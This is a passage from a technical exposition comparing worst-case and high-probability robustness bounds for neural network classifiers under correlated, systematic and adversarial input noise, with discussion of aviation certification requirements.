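The signs of the weights matter as well. If half the weights were 0.01 and the other half −0.01, a change in brightness shared by all pixels would have no effect on the output, although the worst case would still be 0.784. Franceschi and colleagues give a formula that covers both situations for normally distributed noise. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, scaled so that the variances add up to 1. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, random noise must then be longer than the shortest change that alters the class by a factor of order

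$$\frac{\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}.$$

For 784 equal weights, this is 28 if the pixels are independent, 7 if the pixels in each 4 × 4 square share an error, and 1 if all pixels share one error.

Often only part of each error is shared. Suppose a lamp can shift all pixels together by up to 0.01, and each pixel also has an independent error of up to 0.09. Adding the lamp's worst-case effect to Hoeffding's bound for the independent errors gives $0.078 + 0.108 \approx 0.187$. Treating the lamp as another random input in Hoeffding's bound would give 0.353, because the lamp's total weight is so large.

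### Why a small correlation is not reassuring

If every pair of pixels has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the output error is $1 + 783\rho$ times its value for independent pixels. For uniform noise, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 0.016 to 0.144. Adding more pixels at this correlation would leave the standard deviation near 18% of the worst case.

Rare events can cause larger errors with far less correlation. In an earlier example, a lamp raised every pixel by 0.1 in 0.009% of frames, and the bound of 0.120 still held. If the lamp does so in 0.011% of frames, the threshold for $\delta = 10^{-4}$ rises to 0.784. The correlation between any two pixels is then about 0.0003, and the standard deviation of the output error is only 12% higher than for independent noise.

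Credit risk has the same problem. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) considers 1,000 customers who each default with probability 1%, with correlations below 0.1. The number of defaults exceeded with probability 0.1% is roughly 20 in a model fitted before any such rare event has occurred. The correlations allow this number to be 50 times as large, which would mean roughly all 1,000 customers defaulting.

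### Knowing which inputs are independent

We can still bound the tail of a sum of errors if we know which errors are independent of which others, even if the rest depend on each other in unknown ways. Svante Janson published such a bound in 2004. According to the survey *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (2022), he obtained it by breaking the sum into sums of independent variables.

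Suppose we can sort the pixels into $\chi$ groups so that the errors within each group are independent. Let $S_j$ be the contribution of group $j$ to the output error. A form of Hölder's inequality for products of random quantities replaces the factoring step in Chernoff's method:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(S_1 + \dots + S_\chi)}\big] \;\le\; \prod_{j=1}^{\chi} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \chi S_j}\big]^{1/\chi}.$$

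Hoeffding's argument applies to each factor, with $\lambda\chi$ in place of $\lambda$. Multiplying the results gives

$$T = \varepsilon\,\|a\|_2\sqrt{2\chi\ln(1/\delta)},$$

which is $\sqrt{\chi}$ times the bound for independent noise. For squares of 4 × 4 pixels with any dependence inside a square, each group takes one pixel from every square, so $\chi = 16$ and the bound is again 0.48. Janson's theorem uses the fractional chromatic number, which allows overlapping groups and can be slightly smaller than $\chi$. *Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds* (2015) proves the theorem in a new way and adds a version that uses the variances.

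Knowing how the dependence arises can tighten the bound further. Suppose a 30 × 30 sensor has independent errors, and the camera's software averages each 3 × 3 square of readings to produce one of the 784 pixels. Two pixels have independent errors if they are at least three rows or three columns apart, so the pixels can be split into nine groups with independent errors within each group, and Janson's bound is 0.36. The output error can also be written in terms of the original sensor errors. Those are independent and none has a weight above 0.01, so the bound falls to 0.116.

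If we know nothing about how the pixels' errors depend on each other, knowing the exact distribution of each one barely helps. All pixels could have the same error, so for uniform noise no valid threshold is below 0.7838.

*Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) handles input noise that is only partly known. A copula is a function that describes how variables depend on each other, separately from their individual distributions. The method starts with a range of possible copulas and with distributions that assign probability to intervals instead of exact values. It propagates both through the network's layers to obtain guaranteed bounds on the probability that the output is safe. The hull method of Li and colleagues instead assumes that the dependence is known and models it with a normal distribution with a given covariance matrix.

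### When only the mean and covariance are known

Measurements often provide an estimate of the noise's mean and covariance, but not of its full distribution. Suppose the output error $S$ has mean zero and variance $V$. For any $u \ge 0$, Markov's inequality applied to $(S+u)^2$ gives

$$\Pr(S \ge t) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[(S+u)^2]}{(t+u)^2} = \frac{V + u^2}{(t+u)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $u = V/t$, which gives Cantelli's inequality:

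$$\Pr(S \ge t) \le \frac{V}{V + t^2}, \qquad T_{\text{Cantelli}} = \sqrt{V\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}.$$

At $\delta = 10^{-4}$ this is practically the same as Chebyshev's threshold. For uncorrelated pixels with the variance of uniform noise, that threshold is 1.62, about twice the worst case.

The mean and variance of $S$ alone give no better bound. An $S$ that equals 1.62 with probability $10^{-4}$ and −0.00016 otherwise has the right mean and variance. An error of size $t$ with probability $\delta$ adds only about $\delta t^2$ to the variance, so the variance can be small even when a rare error is very large.

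Adding the noise radius rules out an error of 1.62, but not one of 0.784. A lamp could raise every pixel by 0.1 in 0.011% of frames while the errors in the other frames cancel slightly more than independent errors would. All correlations can then be exactly zero. With $n$ equal weights and the variance of uniform noise, Cantelli's bound improves on the worst case only if

$$\delta > \frac{1}{3n+1},$$

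or 0.0425% for 784 inputs. At $\delta = 10^{-4}$ it would take more than 3,333 inputs.

Zero correlation is a much weaker condition than independence. It restricts only the average product of each pair of noise values, and a rare event that affects every pixel barely changes those averages.

Stronger assumptions improve the bound gradually. If the noise is uniform and the errors in every set of four pixels are independent, the average of $S^4$ is at most $3V^2$, and Markov's inequality applied to $S^4$ gives a threshold of 0.213. Full independence lowers the threshold to 0.069.

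### Limiting the average of the worst errors

*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) uses the mean and covariance to limit how severe failures are as well as how often they occur. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of draws. The worst-case CVaR is the largest CVaR over all distributions with the given mean and covariance. If the worst-case CVaR is at most zero, the loss is positive in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of draws, and negative losses within the worst fraction must offset any positive ones.

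For the running example the calculation is short. If $S$ averages $m$ over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of draws, it must average $-\alpha m/(1-\alpha)$ over the others to have mean zero. The variance is then at least $m^2\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so

$$m \;\le\; \sqrt{V\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}.$$

This equals Cantelli's threshold with $\alpha$ in place of $\delta$, but it bounds an average as well as a probability. It is again 1.62 at $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, but at $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 0.048, below Hoeffding's bound of 0.060 for a failure probability of 10%. The moments are therefore useful when a fairly large failure probability is acceptable.

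A network is nonlinear, so its output variance does not follow directly from the input covariance. Kishida builds on a method from *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) and related work by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas. It has four steps:

1. Choose a quadratic function of the input whose worst-case CVaR is at most zero. The mean and covariance are enough to check this.
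2. Describe each ReLU by quadratic conditions. If its input is $z$ and its output is $y$, then $y \ge 0$, $y \ge z$ and $y(y - z) = 0$.
3. Write the safety requirement as a quadratic loss that depends on the network's input and output.
4. Search for multipliers of the ReLU conditions that prove that the loss never exceeds the input function from the first step. The worst-case CVaR of the loss is then also at most zero.

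The last step is to solve a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices that standard software can handle. The matrix has one row for each input and hidden unit, plus one extra row, so the method needs a lot of computation for large networks.

Kishida first tested the method on a control system with two state variables and a controller with three hidden units. The aim was to find an ellipse that contains the next state at risk levels (allowed failure probabilities) of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The current state had mean zero and variance 1/4 in each direction. A uniform distribution on a disk of radius 1 has these moments, but the method's input region is a disk of radius 2.24 at level 0.1 and shrinks to radius 1 only at level 0.5. If we know that the state stays within the disk of radius 1, that limit is therefore more informative than the moments at risk levels below 0.5.

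The resulting ellipses were identical to those from the 2019 method, and Kishida also proves this for this type of region. Some samples from Student's t-distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, fell outside the ellipses.

The second test used a risk level of 0.2 and a classifier for 8 × 8 images of digits, with 32 hidden units and 98% accuracy. Kishida drew random inputs from six distributions with the mean and covariance of the images labelled "6", so the randomness represents variation in handwriting, not measurement error. The margin in the table is the score for 6 minus the highest other score.

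| Input distribution | Average margin | Classified as 6 | Average margin in the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.1 | 100% | 6.45 |
| Normal | 7.1 | 100% | 4.28 |
| Power law | 7.6 | 97.3% | 3.94 |
| Lognormal | 7.4 | 98.6% | 3.87 |
| Weibull | 7.3 | 98.5% | 3.83 |
| Student's t | 5.8 | 94.3% | −0.09 |

Kishida expected the guarantee to cover all six distributions because they share the same moments, but the last average is slightly negative. The paper does not explain this. It may be because the guarantee applies to each rival digit separately, while the table uses the closest rival in each draw, which gives a lower average.

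Neither experiment used a risk level below 0.1. At a risk level of $10^{-4}$, the input region in the first experiment would have a radius of about 71, although the uniform samples all lie within a disk of radius 1.

### Systematic error

If the mean of the noise is known, one can correct for it. If we know only that each pixel's mean error lies between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, the bound needs an additional worst-case term:

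$$T = \beta\,\|a\|_1 + \varepsilon\,\|a\|_2\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

In the running example this threshold is $7.84\,\beta + 0.120$. If the unknown mean can be as large as 0.01, a tenth of the noise radius, the threshold rises to 0.199. At $\beta = 0.015$ the systematic part, $7.84\,\beta$, is about as large as the random part, 0.120, and above $\beta = 0.085$ the total exceeds the worst case.

Taking more measurements does not remove the systematic term. Averaging the output over 100 noisy images of the same scene lowers the random term from 0.120 to 0.012 but leaves the systematic term at 0.078. Calibration against a known target can reduce the systematic term, but only down to the error in the target itself.

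If each camera's fixed error pattern is random, with independent offsets of mean zero, Hoeffding's bound applies, but its failure probability is taken over cameras rather than images. Up to one camera in 10,000 may have an output error above 0.120, and that camera will have it in every image.

### Random noise and the shortest adversarial change

An opponent who can choose all the noise can produce the worst case, so only a worst-case bound applies. Researchers have studied the difference between chosen and random noise since the first studies of adversarial examples. Most of this work measures noise by its Euclidean length.

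Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, showed that for linear classifiers with $d$ inputs, random noise must be larger than adversarial noise by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ to change the class. The shortest change that alters the class is perpendicular to the decision boundary, the surface where two classes have equal scores. Only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the length of a random change lies along that perpendicular direction.

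Their example also connects adversarial noise with errors shared across pixels. Each image contains a vertical or a horizontal line, and every pixel is brighter by a small amount $a$ in the first class and darker by $a$ in the second. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by total brightness, without detecting the direction of the line. The shortest adversarial change shifts every pixel by $a$, which a small change in lighting could also do. For a 28 × 28 image with $a = 0.01$, independent noise would typically need a size of about 0.28 per pixel to have the same effect.

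The factor $\sqrt{d}$ describes typical noise, and it shrinks if only a small failure probability is allowed. With 784 inputs the factor is 28, but one random direction in 10,000 crosses a flat boundary within about 7.5 times the shortest distance. For noise limited in each coordinate, Franceschi and colleagues replace $\sqrt{d}$ with $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, the square root of the effective number of inputs. If there are many inputs and the weights $w$ point in a random direction, the effective number is about 64% of the total.

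*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* finds a similar contrast in training. For linear regression with normally distributed inputs, requiring robustness to most perturbations adds error that vanishes as the number of inputs grows, while requiring robustness to all of them adds error that does not vanish.

### Semi-random noise

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied an opponent with partial control. The $d$-dimensional input space contains a random subspace of dimension $m$, and the opponent may choose any change within it. With $m = 1$ the direction is random, and with $m = d$ the opponent has full control. A random subspace preserves about a fraction $m/d$ of the squared length of the weight vector, so the shortest successful change is about

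$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

times the shortest unrestricted one. An opponent who controls 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long, whatever the number of inputs.

The theorem's bounds are tight for large $m$ but loose for purely random noise. For two classes, at the setting plotted in the paper, the factor for purely random noise lies between $0.31\sqrt{d}$ and $33\sqrt{d}$ with probability at least 70%.

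The result extends to nonlinear classifiers if the boundary is nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure its curvature $\kappa$ by fitting balls against it from both sides. If the smallest of these largest-fitting balls has radius $R$, then $\kappa = 1/R$. Let $r$ be the shortest adversarial distance to a rival class. Their condition is

$$\kappa\, r \;\le\; \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

where $\zeta$ is a constant close to 1 for large $m$.

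The factor $m/d$ reflects how far the noise travels. Semi-random noise moves about $r\sqrt{d/m}$ before it reaches the boundary, mostly parallel to it. Over that distance, a surface of radius $R$ bends away from its tangent plane by about $r^2 d/(2mR)$, which must be small compared with $r$. With $m = d/100$, $R$ must be at least 500 times $r$. For purely random noise on 784 inputs, it must be at least 3,920 times $r$. Using the theorem's constant at the plotted setting raises this to more than four million times $r$.

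### What the experiments tested

Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 random samples for each. They searched for the shortest adversarial change in random subspaces containing between 1/100 and all of the dimensions. The ratio of its length to that of the shortest unrestricted change averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted $\sqrt{d/m}$, with standard deviations of up to 0.34.

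The agreement is strong evidence in the semi-random case, but the table does not test purely random noise, because even the smallest subspaces had about 8 dimensions on MNIST and 1,500 on ImageNet. Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional sections of the boundaries instead of measuring $\kappa$ directly. These sections looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of two classes met. The theorem assumes a smooth boundary, but a ReLU network's boundary can have corners, where $\kappa$ is infinite.

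Franceschi and colleagues replaced the curvature condition with one that allows corners. It requires only that, near the input, the boundary lie between two parallel planes. They tested random noise on VGG-19, an image classifier, with 200 ImageNet images and a failure probability of 1.5%. Their estimate contains one constant, which they had fitted to a linear MNIST classifier, and with the same value it accurately predicted the noise level for VGG-19.

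They also used the estimate to predict how coarsely an image's pixels can be rounded without changing its classification. On 8,000 images, the predictions approximated the number of bits that VGG-19 needed, and most images could be reduced to about 3 bits per colour value. The rounding included dithering, which scatters the errors to make the image look better, so the errors were not exactly the independent uniform noise assumed in the theory.

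A third test, on 30,000 images, applied normally distributed noise only to nearly white pixels. At a failure probability of 15%, the ratio of random to adversarial length was mostly within the predicted range of $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{d}$ to $2\sqrt{d}$. For images with many white pixels, the network was sometimes more robust than predicted. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so noise on them does not point in a random direction relative to the boundary.

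None of these tests reached a failure probability near $10^{-4}$. The gap can also be smaller than the formula for equal weights suggests. For the MNIST network with two layers of 20 units, Anderson and Sojoudi's sampled radius at $\delta = 0.001$ was only about five times the exact worst-case radius, while a linear margin with 784 equal weights would give a factor of 16.

### Later results on adversarial noise

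Later work supports the finding that partial control is enough for an attack. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) cites an attack on ImageNet classifiers that changed as few as 1,665 random coordinates out of about 150,000 and succeeded in more than 98.6% of cases. For this attack, $\sqrt{d/m}$ is 9.5. An opponent who can choose the subspace may do better. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) measures success rates in random subspaces and says that specific subspaces are likely to give higher rates.

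The 2016 theorem gives the ratio between random and adversarial distances, but does not show that the adversarial distance is small. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves this for convolutional networks with random weights and two classes. With probability at least 95%, a single step along the gradient changes the class. If most pixels are not close to zero, the step has length of order $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$, where $\|x\|_2$ is the length of the image vector. This is essentially the shortest possible, because even a random linear classifier needs a change of that order.

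The simplified version of their argument uses three facts that hold with high probability. The output is at most some constant $A$ in size, its gradient at the input has length at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2A/C$. Following the gradient over that distance therefore changes the output by at least

$$\frac{2A}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4A}{3},$$

which is enough to reverse its sign. The third fact plays a similar role to the nearly flat boundary in the 2016 theorem, but here it is proved and not assumed.

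The theorem covers untrained networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. It excludes ReLUs, although Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to work for them. It therefore shows that small adversarial changes can exist without training, but not that they remain after training.

### Bounds against an opponent with partial control

When the noise is limited in each coordinate, we can again add a worst-case term to a tail bound. Suppose an opponent controls 78 of the 784 pixels in the running example, and the others have independent mean-zero noise. The opponent can move the output by at most 0.078, and Hoeffding's bound for the other 706 pixels is 0.114, for a total of 0.192. The total bound holds even if the opponent sees the random noise before acting.

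If the opponent can also choose which pixels to control, the bound depends on whether they choose before or after seeing the noise. An opponent who sees the noise first can pick pixels whose errors are close to −0.1 and move them to 0.1. Each such change raises the output by up to 0.002, twice as much as before, so the bound becomes $0.120 + 0.156 = 0.276$.

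## When a bound that allows rare failures is worth having

In the running example, the worst-case error is 0.784. Under uniform noise, the error exceeds 0.060 with probability $10^{-4}$. Both numbers are exact, and the first is 13 times the second. The smaller number is worth having only if it changes a decision and rare failures are acceptable where the network operates.

### Two kinds of looseness

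A bound can be loose because its guarantee is weak or because its value is larger than that guarantee requires. The threshold of 0.060 carries a weaker guarantee than 0.784 because one draw in 10,000 may exceed it, and a better calculation cannot remove those exceptions.

Hoeffding's bound of 0.120 has the same failure probability, but it is twice as large as necessary for uniform noise. Bernstein's bound removes most of this numerical excess. Part of the excess arises because Hoeffding's bound also covers random-sign noise, for which the exact threshold is 0.104. Relaxation slack in worst-case bounds is the same kind of excess.

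An experiment in *Cascading Robustness Verification* proved more images robust by improving the calculation, without weakening the guarantee. On an MNIST network, a verifier based on semidefinite programming proved 22% of the images robust in 156 minutes. Running a faster linear method first, and the semidefinite one only where it was needed, proved 36% in 72 minutes. In the first run, the semidefinite solver had often failed to converge.

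At most 48% of the images could have been robust, which leaves the remaining 12% undecided, though a tighter verifier might still settle them. The network either misclassifies the other 52% without noise or fails on them under some allowed noise, so no worst-case certificate exists for them. Only a weaker guarantee can help for those it classifies correctly without noise.

### The margin test

Suppose the margin has the weights of the running example and a clean value of 0.3. The worst-case error is larger than 0.3, so some noise within the radius changes the class. Hoeffding's bound is smaller than 0.3, so independent mean-zero noise changes the class with probability at most $10^{-4}$. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the margin itself lowers this limit to about $10^{-25}$. Someone who can accept rare failures would use the network here, even though the worst-case bound alone would lead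 them to reject it.

The table extends the comparison to other margins, for independent uniform noise and a permitted failure probability of $10^{-4}$.

| Clean margin | What one can prove | Does allowing rare failures change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.784 | No noise within the radius changes the class | No |
| 0.120 to 0.784 | Hoeffding's bound is small enough | Yes |
| 0.072 to 0.120 | Bernstein's bound is small enough | Yes, if the variance is known |
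| 0.060 to 0.072 | The failure probability is low enough, but neither bound proves it | Only with a tighter calculation or sampling |
| Below 0.060 | The failure probability is above $10^{-4}$ | No |

For a nonlinear network, one can compare the noise radius with the worst-case and probabilistic certified radii. For an adversarially trained two-layer convolutional network with tanh units, Weng and colleagues found an average radius of 0.128 in the worst case and 0.375 with 99.99% probability. If a camera had errors of up to 0.2 per pixel, typically only the probabilistic certificate would cover them. For their seven-layer Tiny ImageNet network, the radii were 0.0725 and 0.0737, so allowing rare failures matters only if the noise radius falls within that 2% gap, and few sensor specifications are that precise.

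### Repeated exposure

Over $N$ draws of noise, the expected number of failures is at most $\delta N$. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one failure is at most

$$1 - (1-\delta)^N \approx 1 - e^{-\delta N}.$$

At 30 frames per second, a camera produces 108,000 frames an hour. If the failure probability per frame really is $10^{-4}$, the network fails about eleven times an hour on average, and the chance of at least one failure exceeds one half in under four minutes. With a margin of 0.3 on every frame, Hoeffding's inequality limits the expected number of failures to about $10^{-20}$ an hour. One should therefore use the actual margin to bound the failure probability before rejecting a network for too many expected failures.

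A system can also be designed to tolerate isolated failures. If it acts only after three wrong frames in a row, and the noise is independent from frame to frame, a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ per frame gives a probability of $10^{-12}$ that any given three consecutive frames all fail. A fixed error pattern in the sensor would remove this benefit.

The random-noise attacks by Weng and colleagues show the effect of repetition on real networks. In the experiment on a small MNIST network described earlier, attacks using up to 300,000 random draws per image succeeded on 25 of 100 images with uniform noise and on 72 with random-sign noise.

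These percentages can be far larger than the probability that a single draw fails. An image on which a single draw fails with probability $p$ counts as a success with probability $1-(1-p)^{300{,}000}$. For $p = 10^{-5}$, that is 95%. If all 25 images were of this kind, a single draw on a randomly chosen image would fail with probability 0.0000025, 100,000 times smaller than 25%. The published rates do not distinguish such images from images on which half of all draws fail.

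For an image that survived all 300,000 draws, we can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below about 0.000015. We can use the success rate to estimate how many images would fail at least once if a camera recorded each unchanging scene for 2.8 hours.

The linear example suggests why the two noise laws gave such different results. The largest of 300,000 errors is typically about 4.5 standard deviations, or 0.073 for uniform noise and 0.126 for random-sign noise. If an image's margin lies between these values, the search would usually find an error larger than the margin under random-sign noise but not under uniform noise.

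A search can also find failures in a network with a probabilistic certificate. For the adversarially trained network with tanh units, the average certified radius at 99.99% was 0.375. At the smaller radius of 0.30, the attacks succeeded on 16% of images with uniform noise and 54% with random-sign noise. These results are compatible because a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ allows an average of 30 failures in 300,000 draws.

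The success rates also vary irregularly with the noise radius. For a two-layer network with arctan units, uniform noise succeeded on 22% of images at a radius of 0.20, 7% at 0.25 and 18% at 0.30. Larger noise would normally change more classifications, so the images or the number of draws probably differed between runs.

### Tolerated failure rates in aviation

How many failures are acceptable depends on the consequences of each one. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives limits for the systems of large aircraft in its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Each limit is a maximum average probability per flight hour for one kind of failure.

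The last two columns convert the limits to the running example, assuming a network processes 30 frames per second and every wrong frame causes the failure in question.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Limit per frame | Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, possible injuries | About $10^{-5}$ | $9 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.190 |
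| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About $10^{-7}$ | $9 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.208 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About $10^{-9}$ | $9 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.225 |

On paper, a margin of 0.3 meets even the strictest limit.

The figure of $10^{-9}$ dates from the British certification of Concorde and the rules that followed it. In the 1960s, the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. That gave a target of $10^{-7}$ per flight hour for all system causes together. The authority then assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, as in a union bound, which gave $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for each.

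The FAA requires more than a low failure probability. No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable, with narrow exceptions for failures that are not credible at all. Several failures count as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. A network whose wrong output alone could cause a crash would therefore need an independent safeguard, whatever its $\delta$. Under the guidance, a calculation alone is also generally insufficient to show that a failure is "extremely improbable", the term for the $10^{-9}$ category.

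The FAA also limits how manufacturers can average risk over a flight. If a failure can occur only in certain phases, the manufacturer should assess the risk in those phases and not spread it over the whole flight. By the same reasoning, good results on easy images recorded during cruise should not offset errors on difficult images recorded during landing.

### What regulators ask of machine learning

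Machine-learning components are not yet common in the most critical aircraft functions. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares how the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approach certifying them.

Aviation software has assurance levels, and the two strictest, A and B, are normally for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. EASA will at first exclude machine learning from both levels, and it will accept only networks trained on labelled data before deployment. It also asks for quantified limits on how much worse a network may perform on new data, and for evidence that the network withstands small input disturbances.

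The FAA has been working from individual projects. In meetings with industry, it described properties that an applicant should turn into requirements and then verify on the deployed network, including the expected error, the statistical confidence in the output and the sensitivity to an input perturbation. An early project, by Collins Aerospace, was a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and it was at level D because the pilot makes the decision. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a joint industry standard then due in mid-2026 would cover only levels C and D.

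In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026, the agency opened a consultation on wider technical guidance. According to EASA (2026), the draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations without a human present.

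In a summary for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) expects applicants to test robustness, link the results to the aircraft's safety assessment and watch for declining performance after deployment. EASA also states that the use of AI cannot lower safety expectations. The summary sets no failure probability for input noise and does not specify which kind of bound an applicant should use.

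### Evidence for a very small failure rate

A high-probability bound holds only if its assumptions about the noise hold. Let $q$ be the probability that they fail on a given frame, for example because a lamp brightens every pixel. Then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \;\le\; q + \delta.$$

If $q$ is $10^{-6}$, reducing $\delta$ from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-25}$ barely changes the total, so most of the evidence for a very small failure rate must concern $q$.

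Small departures from the assumptions can change the bound greatly. With a margin of 0.3, an average error of 0.01 per pixel in the harmful direction raises Hoeffding's bound from $10^{-25}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{-14}$, which exceeds the table's per-frame limit for catastrophic failures. If instead the pixels in each 4 × 4 square share an error, the bound rises to 2.8%.

Operating records alone cannot establish a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour. Doing so at 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 1,500 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. The evidence has to come mainly from knowledge of how the errors arise.

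For Hoeffding's bound, this means evidence for each of its assumptions:

- **Radius:** tests of the sensor across its permitted temperatures, ages and operating conditions, with a way to detect readings from a faulty sensor.
- **Mean:** calibration against a known reference, with a worst-case term for the remaining systematic error.
- **Independence:** an examination of everything the inputs share, such as lighting, power supply and image processing.

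The FAA similarly wants manufacturers to justify the data and assumptions in any safety calculation. Where they cannot validate an assumption that matters, they should add conservatism or show that the conclusion does not depend on it. The FAA's examples of common causes include excessive voltage and the failure of a sensor that supplies several systems. For a condition the aircraft is designed to meet, such as flight in cloud, the calculation should usually assume the condition is present. A manufacturer can use a lower probability if the FAA already accepts one or if reliable data support it.

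Even a perfect noise model accounts for only part of the failure rate, because the output error does not include mistakes on clean inputs. The MNIST networks that Le and Cao trained misclassified about one clean image in 190. For such a network, reducing noise's contribution to the failure rate from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-9}$ would barely change the total number of wrong answers.

### The case for worst-case bounds

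An opponent can choose the noise instead of drawing it from the stated distribution. Even one who knows nothing about the network can submit random noise until the network fails, which takes 10,000 attempts on average if the failure probability is $10^{-4}$. Weng and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which random noise fooled Google's image-recognition service. Defences supported only by tests are also vulnerable, because attackers often defeat them by adapting the attack, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* notes. A worst-case bound covers all these strategies as long as the opponent's noise stays within the radius.

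The FAA's rates don't cover an opponent's actions. They include external events such as lightning and bird strikes, but the FAA excludes sabotage and other intentional acts from that category.

Worst-case bounds also require less knowledge of the noise. It may be correlated, biased or different from one day to the next, and only its radius needs to be verified. Verifying the radius still takes evidence, because a broken sensor can exceed any specified limit.

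A worst-case bound is also easier to use when the network is part of a larger system. Suppose engineers have proved that a controller remains stable if the network's output error never exceeds 0.8. The worst-case bound of 0.784 meets this condition. A threshold of 0.120 that the error may sometimes exceed does not guarantee it, so the engineers would have to account for the failure probability in the rest of the proof. Bezzecchi and colleagues list this difficulty among the concerns about machine learning in aircraft, where the surrounding systems are mostly deterministic.

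Rare failures are harder to account for in a feedback loop. A controller that updates 100 times a second takes 360,000 steps in an hour, so a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ per step allows an average of 36 failures an hour. Each clean input also depends on earlier outputs, and therefore on earlier noise, so the bound must hold for every input the system can reach. One large error may move the system to inputs the bound does not cover.

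### The case for probabilistic bounds

Two cases with the same worst-case verdict can differ greatly in risk. Marzari and colleagues object that formal verifiers count a single bad input as much as a large unsafe region. In the running example, the worst-case error is slightly too large for a clean margin of 0.78, so the verdict is "not robust", but the probability of a failure under independent uniform noise is below $10^{-1690}$. With a margin of 0.05, the verdict is the same, but about one draw in 1,000 fails.

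Marzari and colleagues also point out that worst-case methods provide no useful information once the noise exceeds the certified radius. For large networks, the certified radius may be far smaller than the noise of any real sensor. Requiring a worst-case certificate would then rule out every available network, including those that almost never fail.

This argument is strongest where the noise has a physical source that engineers can measure. Weng and colleagues recommend probabilistic certificates when the noise distribution is known, or when successful attacks are possible but rare. However, if a certificate is weak only because the relaxation is loose, allowing rare failures may not strengthen it much, as PROVEN's small gains on deeper networks showed.

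A small failure probability also does not limit the size of a failure, as Marzari and colleagues acknowledge for one of their own guarantees. They describe probabilistic methods as a complement to formal ones. In practice, an engineer can try the worst-case bound first, turn to a high-probability bound if it leaves too small a margin, and still use the worst-case bound as a limit on the damage when a failure occurs.

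### Which bound fits which situation

| Situation | Suitable bound | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | High-probability bound, reported with the worst case | Tests can support the assumptions about the noise. Shared and systematic errors need a worst-case term. |
| Quantisation | Worst case for 8-bit images; possibly a high-probability bound for coarser rounding | Rounding to 8 bits moves the example output by at most 0.015. At 3 bits the limit is 0.56, but neighbouring pixels in flat areas can share the same rounding error. |
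| Public interface open to attack | Worst case | Users can choose the noise, or repeat random noise until the network fails. |
| Closed control loop | Worst case over all reachable inputs; otherwise a high-probability bound that covers every step | Errors affect later inputs, and one failure can take the system outside the analysed region. |
| Very small $\delta$ | Worst case if the margin allows it; otherwise a high-probability bound with an independent safeguard | The chance that the noise model is wrong may be much larger than $\delta$. |
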